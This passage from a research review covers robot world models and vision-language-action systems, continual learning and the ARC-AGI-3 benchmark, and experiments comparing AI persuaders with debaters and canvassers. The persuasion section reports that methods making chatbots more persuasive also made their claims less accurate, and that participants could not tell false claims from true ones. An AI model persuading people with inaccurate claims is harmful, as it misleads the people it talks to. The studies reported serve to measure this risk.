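and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Here *x* is the clip with blocks hidden, *y* is the complete clip, Δ marks the hidden positions, *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor and *Ē* is the copy. The bars mean adding up the differences while ignoring their signs. If the predictor outputs (3, 1) and the right answer is (5, 2), the penalty is 2 + 1 = 3.

An encoder could reduce this penalty to zero by giving every scene the same embedding, which would be useless. To prevent that, the program sets the copy's weights to a running average of the main encoder's past weights, so they change slowly, instead of training the copy to reduce the penalty.

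When a network predicts embeddings instead of the picture itself, its encoder can leave out details nobody can predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a windy tree, and keep the path of a moving car. A network that has to produce every pixel is penalized for each misplaced leaf. LeCun makes a stronger claim in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, saying that generative models do not work in the real world at all. That goes too far, because some of the robot systems described below predict video and work reasonably well.

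Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on recordings of people cooking. After some extra training, the system had to predict what the cook would do one second later. Its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. It was less accurate when predicting further ahead.

### From prediction to movement

A model can learn from video what tends to happen next, but a robot also has to predict the effects of its own movements. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Each action consisted of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the opening of the gripper. The network learned to predict the embedding of the next frame from the current scene and an action. This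 makes it a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change.

The robot's goal is a photograph, for instance of the gripper holding the cup. The software turns the photograph into an embedding and then tries 800 random actions inside the world model, without moving the arm. For each action, it measures the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's embedding. It keeps the best candidates, generates new ones close to them, and repeats this ten times. The arm then carries out the chosen action, the camera takes another picture, and planning starts again. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, compared with four minutes for a rival world model that generated video.

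A vision-language-action model (VLA) skips this search. Developers start with a network that can already answer questions about images, then train it on demonstrations, usually recorded while a person steers a robot by remote control. Each demonstration pairs camera images and an instruction with the movements the person made. The network learns to produce similar movements from similar images and instructions.

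*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design. A network with 4 billion weights processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, combines the result with the current position of the robot's hands and outputs the next 32 steps of movement. Each step has 108 numbers, with nine for the position and orientation of each of the two wrists and ten fingertips. The action expert starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a movement. Other VLAs, including Google's RT-2, output movements as tokens, the way an LLM outputs words. World-action models, a related type, learn to predict video of the scene as well as the movements.

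### Results with a real arm

In October 2026, Meta researchers published *RoboJEPA*, a successor to V-JEPA 2 (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026). They trained world models of eight sizes on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence. None of the systems below had extra training for the tasks it was tested on.

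| System | Form of the goal | Attempts per task | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, cup | Photographs | 20 | 65% | Not tested | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2, box | Photographs | 20 | 25% | Not tested | 65% |
| Largest RoboJEPA | One photograph | 30 | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | Written instruction | 50 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The rows are not a fair comparison. For picking and placing, V-JEPA 2 received two photographs of intermediate stages and one of the final result, while RoboJEPA received only the final photograph. π0.5 may have failed at lifting because the word "lift" was rare in its training data. RoboJEPA's number of attempts is also uncertain. Zholus and colleagues report 30, but some of their lifting percentages, such as 2% and 8%, are impossible with 30 attempts.

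V-JEPA 2's results are more impressive because it was tested in two laboratories that had contributed none of its training data. On the same tasks, Octo, an older robot model that learned by imitation, grasped the cup in 15% of attempts and never grasped the box. However, Assran and colleagues had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

RoboJEPA's main contribution is a formula for how the world model's prediction error falls with computing power:

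*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* *C*<sup>α − γ ln *C*</sup>

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, *E* is the error that would remain no matter how much computation was used, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Zholus and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to 2 billion weights, and it closely predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. As computation increased, the models in simulated kitchens could first move the arm to a target, then do so while holding an object, then reach around an obstacle, and finally push an object across a counter.

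On the real arm, larger models were better at grasping and lifting. Picking and placing improved less steadily, rising from 17% with the smallest model to 31% with a middle-sized one, then falling to 27% with the largest. The fitted error is already close to the floor, *E*, so an even larger model trained the same way on the same data would probably gain little.

### Learning from people's hands

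Recording robots is expensive because someone has to buy and steer them. Giving people cameras to wear while they cook or tidy up is much cheaper. Software can track their hands in the video and turn the movements into training data for robots.

The largest video collections now exceed anything a child could see. *EgoScale* (2026), from NVIDIA and two American universities, used 20,854 hours of first-person video and found that prediction error fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of hours, so each tenfold increase in video reduced the error by the same amount. A robot hand that could move in 22 independent ways had an average success rate 54% higher with the video training than without it. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) recounts that Dyna Robotics has since used a million hours for its Dyna-2 system and reports further gains.

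Human video may be better than robot data for the first stage of training. *HumanScale* (2026) compared equal amounts of the two, up to 5,000 hours, and found that human video worked better, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers call the result preliminary.

Yuan and colleagues ran a more controlled test of whether more hours of video help. They kept the robot data and training length fixed and varied only the amount of human video, from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. Their VLA's error in predicting wrist movements on a real robot fell by 20.2%. Its success rate on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and their world-action model's rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so a hundredfold increase in video brought 13 or 14 more successes per model. Either gain alone could be due to chance, but the fact that both models improved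 makes that somewhat less likely.

*HuRo* (2026) reports much larger gains from human video converted into robot-style data. A real robot's average completion score rose from 51.5% to 80.3%, and from 34.9% to 72.2% when the researchers moved the objects or changed the look of the scene, for example with a checked tablecloth. The starting points may explain part of the difference between the two studies. *HuRo* compares its full collection with no such video, while the smallest amount in Yuan and colleagues' test was already about 18 hours, and on a logarithmic curve the first hours add the most.

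Performance improves with more hours of video. Prediction error falls fairly regularly, but it is harder to say how many more tasks a robot will complete. Variety also matters, since wrist errors were 2.8 to 5.7 times as high when Yuan and colleagues took a similar number of hours from one source as when they mixed sources.

### New objects, new homes and new tasks

Researchers use "unseen" for anything from a new tablecloth to a new kind of task, and success rates vary accordingly. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested a real robot arm on jobs with several steps, such as clearing a table, using objects absent from its training. With 10 attempts per task, the vision-language-action (VLA) model scored 82.5%, compared with 47.5% for a version without the researchers' extra training. Both scores include credit for partly finished jobs.

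Whole homes are harder, as the 56% pass rate of Figure's humanoid suggests. Navigating an unfamiliar building is about as difficult, even in simulation. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports success rates of 57.5% and 59.6% on two tests of following written directions.

New tasks seem to be even harder for robots than changed settings. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 averaged 24% on tasks it had not trained on. The systems tested and their scoring rules differ too much for a ranking.

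A company's promotional video of a robot loading a dishwasher shows only that the robot managed it at least once, in a kitchen the company chose. Viewers don't know how many attempts failed first. Figure's home trial is better evidence because the company reported its failures too, though it ran the trial itself.

*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) presents a cheap physical test that other laboratories can copy, intended to make independent checks easier. It tested seven models over more than 800 attempts. ACT, a simple imitation system used as a baseline, folded a towel in two of five attempts under familiar conditions and in none of five when the conditions changed. Success rates can also hide bad behaviour. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) tested leading VLAs in simulation and found many mistakes that the usual scoring does not report.

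### Touch, fingers and second attempts

Most of these robots rely on cameras and the positions of their own joints. Video shows where a person's fingers go but not how hard they press, and LeCun's calculation also leaves out touch. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) gives some idea of how much touch matters. It trained a model to infer touch from video of hands holding objects, using a small amount of real touch data. In 50 test scenes, a planner using this model grasped and lifted the object 43 times, compared with 27 for the same kind of planner using a newer version of V-JEPA 2.

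Fine finger control is improving slowly, if at all. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, more human video reduced errors in moving the wrist from place to place, but had no consistent effect on wrist rotation or finger movements. They suspect that human and robot hands are too different, and that errors in tracking the hands in video blur the small movements. Similarly, in *Embodied Interpretability*, π0.5 took meat off a grill every time but never fit a part onto a square peg or put a shape into a shape sorter, even though it had trained on all three tasks.

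Small failures also add up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), unless it can notice and correct its mistakes, which many robots can't. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) describes tests in which π0.5 and its predecessor π0 failed to grasp an object and did not try again. Their training demonstrations contained no examples of someone reopening the gripper for another attempt. A model that had also trained on videos of people, who often fumble and try again, did make a second attempt.

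## Can AI learn from its own successes and mistakes in unfamiliar situations?

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both helped develop reinforcement learning, think the limits of imitation go far beyond robots that give up after a failed grasp. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI will have to learn mainly from the results of its own actions.

One of their reasons is that useful human data are running out, because developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. The other is that human data can't contain discoveries people haven't made yet. They suggest that an AI trained to reason as people did 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and that only contact with the real world could have corrected it. An agent produces new data by acting, and those data improve as the agent does.

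One example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs. It then generated another 100 million by trial and error with proof software, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

But proof software can check an answer quickly and with certainty, and few workplaces have anything like it. Silver and Sutton accept that reinforcement learning mastered chess, Go and video games but did not extend to messier problems. They propose basing rewards on real results, such as a student's exam marks. For a cake recipe, the reward would depend on whether someone who ate the cake liked it, rather than on an expert's opinion of the recipe. A neural network could combine such results to suit each user's goal, and adjust the combination when the user was unhappy. They offer this as a sketch of one possible approach.

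### Sutton's case against LLMs

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that LLMs mimic people instead of working out what to do. He said an LLM predicts what a person would say, not how the world will respond, and does not change when what happens is unexpected. He also said that text prediction gives an LLM no goal, so it has no standard for telling a good reply from a bad one.

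Patel objected that models often notice halfway through a problem that their approach is failing and try another, and that reinforcement learning gives them the goal of getting the answer right. He asked why developers couldn't start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because its consequences follow from known rules, whereas an agent has to discover how the physical world behaves. He granted that starting from human knowledge isn't necessarily a mistake, but said that in practice researchers who do so get locked into that approach.

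Patel is more convincing than Sutton about goals. Sutton's description fits a model trained only to predict text, but developers now also train models on the results of the models' own attempts. Sutton's argument is stronger about what happens after release. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interviewer suggested that LLM assistants already learn by storing memories about their users. Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." He and Javed, his former student, have a commercial interest in this criticism because they founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. Sutton's own paper with Silver, however, uses a broader definition of learning, which includes adapting to feedback within a conversation without changing the weights.

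### Four places to keep a lesson

An AI agent in its first week as an office assistant might write a report that its manager sends back, because the office puts costs on the first page and shows the figures to the finance team before anyone else. The agent could keep this lesson in four places.

The simplest is its context, the text the model can read while it works. The manager's complaint stays in the conversation, so the agent gets the next report right that afternoon. The agent loses the lesson when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the condition in which a person can't form new memories.

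The agent could also write a note, such as "Costs first; finance sees figures before anyone else", and software could add it to the agent's context every morning. People can read and correct the note, and other copies of the agent can use it. But the agent has to recognise what is worth writing down and find the right note when it matters. After a year there may be thousands of notes, some out of date. Some habits are also hard to put into words, such as how blunt to be with a particular client.

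A skill library stores procedures that work. The agent might save a program that builds the report in the right order, checks the totals and drafts the message to finance, then run it each month without working out the steps again. If the office changes its routine, the program will keep following the old one until someone updates it.

Finally, developers could train the agent's weights on several months of corrected reports. The agent might then write in the office's style without a reminder, and extend that style to documents that no note mentions. Javed says the company behind Cursor, a code editor, already updates the weights of its autocomplete model using data from many users. That helps the model learn habits that programmers share, but it would not teach the model a rule that only one office follows.

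### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small computer games, tests learning within the context and, in some set-ups, through notes. *Schema* (2026) describes the games as 64-by-64 grids whose rules and goals the agent has to discover. The agent tries actions to see what they do, works out what counts as winning, and plans how to win. Later levels combine the same rules into harder puzzles, so the agent needs to remember what it learned earlier. The organisers have published 25 of the games, use 55 for official scores and keep 55 for a competition.

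The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the score for a completed level is

(*h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the human number of actions and *a* is the agent's, with a maximum of 115%. If people need 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Reasoning between moves is free, so the score measures how much contact with the game an agent needs, not how much computation.

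When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. An agent could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, so Astra's score isn't the percentage of games it finished.

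Some of the rise may come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. OpenAI could have done the same with Astra. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did well on a game with common rules but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

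### Letting the model remember its reasoning

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same official games. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each action, except for what it writes down in notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense the older parts of a conversation that gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

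| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did much better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, so what it could remember mattered more than how long it reasoned. On the games it solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, probably because it didn't have to keep working out the same things.

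A person playing under the Standard rules would have to forget her train of thought after every move and start again from her notes. Human players don't have to do this, so the 99.9% is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same simple set-up. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledged its mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown, using Sol, how much difference memory makes.

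Harnesses can also give a model too much help. The Decoder's launch article describes a test in which Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, then 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had done the learning. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings available to every customer. Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source agent toolkit, has since claimed a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, so Astra may not be the only model that was limited by its memory.

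Astra's efficiency is the most surprising result. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. People still cost far less, at about $13 per game compared with about $340 for Astra's 99.9% run.

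In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs, and Astra built something like the office assistant's skill library. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for dealing with moving patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions of how the game would respond with what happened, which is close to what Sutton said LLMs don't do.

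The games are much more structured than office work. Their rules never change, the same action in the same position always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize also makes this point and does not claim that Astra is AGI. The scores also don't show whether playing the earlier games helped Astra play the last one better.

### Why new training can erase old skills

Notes and saved programs could carry lessons from one game to the next, but Sutton wants the weights to change. This is difficult because a neural network uses the same weights for many skills.

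Suppose a tiny network predicts how many days before a meeting the office wants a document. It adds one weight if the document is a report and another if it is for the finance team. Both weights are 1, so it correctly predicts two days for a finance report. Then a new example shows that a non-finance report is due three days ahead. Training the network on this example alone raises the report weight to 3 and leaves the finance weight at 1. The network now gets the new case right, but it predicts four days for a finance report instead of two. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting.

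The network could have learned both rules, with a report weight of 3 and a finance weight of −1. Training didn't reach these weights because it used only the new example. Mixing in old examples, known as replay, would have helped. Developers can also penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier skills.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that most weights would hardly change after a new example. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, so that the network always had units available to learn new skills. Javed says developers would need to train a new model this way from scratch and could not just apply the method to an existing LLM. He and Sutton hope to make it work in the next couple of years, so nobody yet knows whether it works at the scale of a leading LLM.

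### Training that forgets less

Developers can also reduce forgetting by training a model on its own attempts. One explanation, summarised in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), is that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to what the model already does.

Suppose the office accepts two greetings in its letters. The model uses greeting A 60% of the time, greeting B 10% of the time and unacceptable greetings the other 30%. The smallest change that solves the problem is to drop the unacceptable greetings and keep A and B in the same proportions, about 86% and 14%. Training on a demonstration that happens to use B would push the model towards using B every time. A larger change goes with more forgetting, where the size of the change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*<sub>new</sub> ln(*p*<sub>new</sub>/*p*<sub>old</sub>), summed over all the greetings. The divergence is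 ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 for the small change and ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 for the large one.

But reinforcement learning needs a reward, and an office may have only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn from examples without simply copying them. The researchers show an example to one copy of the model, the teacher. Another copy, the student, writes its own answer without seeing it. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The model was more accurate on new tasks than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot substantially less. It also learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

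*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher feedback instead, such as the error message from a failed program. After training a model on programming problems, the researchers tested whether it had become worse at following instructions, chatting and answering knowledge questions. Their method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. When they trained the model to copy the teacher's answers directly, it learned much less and forgot more.

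These results weaken the claim that changing a model's weights must destroy its old skills. But the models learned only a few skills in sequence, far fewer than an employee picks up in a year, and the researchers decided what to teach them and when. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) is also cautious. It describes nearly seamless continual learning as a claimed benefit of these methods and discusses ways that self-distillation can fail.

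### Weeks on the job

In May 2026, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini project, praised current models' coding and mathematics but thought they still could not learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Astra's results, released four months later, show that it can learn from experience in the sense of working out an unfamiliar game from its own moves, usually in fewer moves than people. ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of whether it can get better at a job over months, because people spend about ten minutes on each game.

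AI developers disagree about how serious this gap is. Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the problem may be easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it satisfactorily in 2026. Patel's later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the AI companies' bet that training on millions of tasks will make AI so good at general problem-solving that the gap stops mattering. Patel thinks the companies are throwing away their most valuable data.

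An experiment with the office assistant could test that bet. Over several weeks, the manager would change some of the rules. Researchers would then give the assistant's notes and saved programs to a fresh copy of the model and compare the copy with the assistant on new work. If the copy did as well, frozen weights would be enough for that job. If an assistant whose weights had changed did better, and could still do everything else, Sutton would have good evidence that notes can't replace learning in the weights. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the self-distillation experiments make this comparison.

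Changing an AI's weights on the job would also make it harder to check. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and training models assume that the model stays the same. If each office's assistant kept learning, it could come to behave differently from the model its developer had tested. Copies in different offices would also diverge, and developers would need a way to combine what the copies had learned before all of them could benefit.

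## Is AI more persuasive than skilled people in conversation?

A model with frozen weights can still change someone's mind, because that may take only 15 minutes. People usually doubt AI's persuasiveness not because of memory but because a good human persuader notices when the other person is getting annoyed and can talk about her own life. If those abilities matter a lot, AI should do badly against professional or competitive persuaders.

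### Earlier trials

Researchers first compared AI with ordinary people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short typed debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either OpenAI's GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents were told the person's age, gender, political affiliation and a few other details.

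When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people would move towards their opponent's view were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who had no such details. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.812 to 1). Without the details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person.

The paper originally reported that the personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive than it was without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07 instead of 0.04, so the difference is no longer statistically significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05.

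In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers more for correct answers and paid human persuaders more when a quiz taker chose the answer they had been told to promote. Quiz takers followed the advice of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 67.5% of the time and that of human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was about 10 percentage points when it argued for a wrong answer and 3.5 when it argued for the right one. But Claude became less persuasive as the ten-question quiz went on, and the human persuaders did not.

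*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study with no human persuaders, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 19 LLMs and 76,977 people in the UK. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to recast the issue in moral terms had a smaller effect than that basic instruction. Giving models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point.

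Extra training helped more. The researchers trained a second network to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then had the chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the opinion shift produced by a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

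In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters, and five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of its debates and came sixth out of 21. Raters gave it higher marks than the human debaters for clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and for how convincing it was. Onlookers therefore judged it about as good as an experienced debater, but their ratings don't measure how well it can change the mind of the person it is talking to.

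### Debaters and canvassers

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion in conversation directly, and AI beat 56 elite debaters. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

In three of the experiments, participants answered three questions about a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, and answered the questions again. Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation, in which an AI discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

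The neutral control conversation is necessary because people's answers drift even when nobody tries to persuade them. If average agreement rises by 2 points after the control conversation and by 12 points after a political one, the persuasive effect is 10 points. The researchers also adjusted for each person's starting opinion, the issue and how many conversations the person had already had.

| Human persuaders | Number of people | AI's lead, in points |
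|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The human experts were well prepared. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand and practised for about an hour and a half, and they could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half had held about 10,000 or more conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 points relative to the control, which implies a shift of about 12.8 points for the AI.

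Skill made a difference, since the debaters did 3.6 points better than random members of the public. But people within each group were similarly persuasive. The estimated standard deviation between individual persuaders was about 0.7 points, so a debater two standard deviations above the average would do only 1.4 points better. No individual debater or member of the public did better than the AI.

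Hackenburg and colleagues give a second estimate of AI's lead over the debaters, 6.0 points. The 4.6-point estimate compares the debaters with AI's average performance across all three experiments, which used different sets of models. The 6.0-point estimate compares them only with the AI systems in their own experiment, which did better than that average. This second comparison is cleaner because people were randomly assigned to either a debater or an AI within the same experiment. The 4.6-point estimate draws on more AI conversations and is more cautious, but AI clearly outperformed the debaters in both comparisons.

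### Slowing the AI down

To find out how much the AI's long, almost instant messages mattered, the researchers made some AI systems match human message length and reply time, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds.

The delay was easy to set, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the instruction every day, using the formula

ℓ = (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*)

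where *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished, and ℓ is the new target. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. Its later messages then make up for the earlier ones that were too long.

In the same experiment, 43 of the debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

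| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Difference from unrestricted AI in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive. Coaching may have helped the debaters, whose deficit fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the figures come from different experiments, and the use of different AI models may explain some of the change.

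When AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters were after training against it. It needed its speed to be more persuasive than they were. People who use AI to persuade others by text have no reason to slow it down, so the unrestricted result is more useful for predicting its effects.

The chat software also slowed the human persuaders. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and it did not let people type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker pasting from a file of prepared answers could send much more information than the debaters did.

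### Does the number of claims explain AI's lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they contain more factual claims. They used an automated system to pick out checkable statements, such as a figure for hospital waiting times, and look each one up on the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI.

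The researchers then compared 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI. In a linear fit, the average number of claims in a group's conversations, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89). Counting only accurate claims accounted for 75% (R² = 0.75).

Participants seem to have had little idea which claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to participants feeling they had learned a lot. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

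Other evidence also supports the explanation that AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining gap between AI and people was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Limiting the AI's speed and length lowered ratings of its arguments, and of how much participants had learned, by nearly 12 points each. Ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7 points, while the AI seemed more human than it did without the limits.

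This evidence can't establish that claims are what persuade people. It includes only thirteen averages, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately. The limits reduced the AI's words, speed and claims all at once. A person who receives 294 words in a second may be persuaded because she has no time to think of objections, however many facts the message contains. When the researchers analyzed claims and words together, claims had the stronger link with persuasion, but this kind of analysis can't easily separate two quantities that rise and fall together. A better test would fix the length and delay of the messages and vary only the number of claims.

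The 2025 experiments with 19 LLMs come closer because the researchers randomly chose which instruction each model received. The instruction to give facts and evidence increased the number of claims and the persuasive effect, but it could also have changed the tone or structure of the messages.

Even if claims do persuade, they could do so in several ways. Each new claim might add a little. A long list might be more likely to include the one point that a particular person cares about. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them.

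Liu and colleagues instead attributed AI's success to LLMs expressing more conviction than people. That does not fit the 2026 results, in which the AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders. Adjusting for such language did not reduce the AI systems' lead.

The GPT-4 debates partly fit the explanation that AI persuades by giving more information. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human opponents wrote more than it did. GPT-4 had no significant advantage without personal details about its opponents, but with them it beat people despite its short messages. The amount of information may therefore be the main source of AI's lead, but not the only one.

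In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts, though they should have been if empathy and personal stories give people an edge, as the doubters argue. This isn't a controlled test of storytelling, because persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves.

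### Asking for money

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In a second study, telling models to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to act, for example by signing a petition. Any lead AI has in changing people's views on policy might therefore disappear when they have more to lose than they do by agreeing with a statement.

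The last of the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with donations to Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants had a typed conversation with a canvasser, an AI or a neutral AI partner, then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

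The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told it to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, because this kind of information had moved people to act in earlier studies.

Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, by 6 percentage points, and those who gave after talking to the AI gave about 13 pence more on average. Participants also rated the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They rated it higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, with the largest gap in helping them plan how they would give. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

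The AI clearly outperformed the canvassers at their own kind of work, but the conditions did not suit them. Canvassers normally talk to people, and here they had to type. The AI also had an instruction based on research into what makes people act. The money was a small sum that participants had only just received, which is much easier to ask for than the average of about £36.50 that AppcoUK's donors gave.

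### How long the effects last

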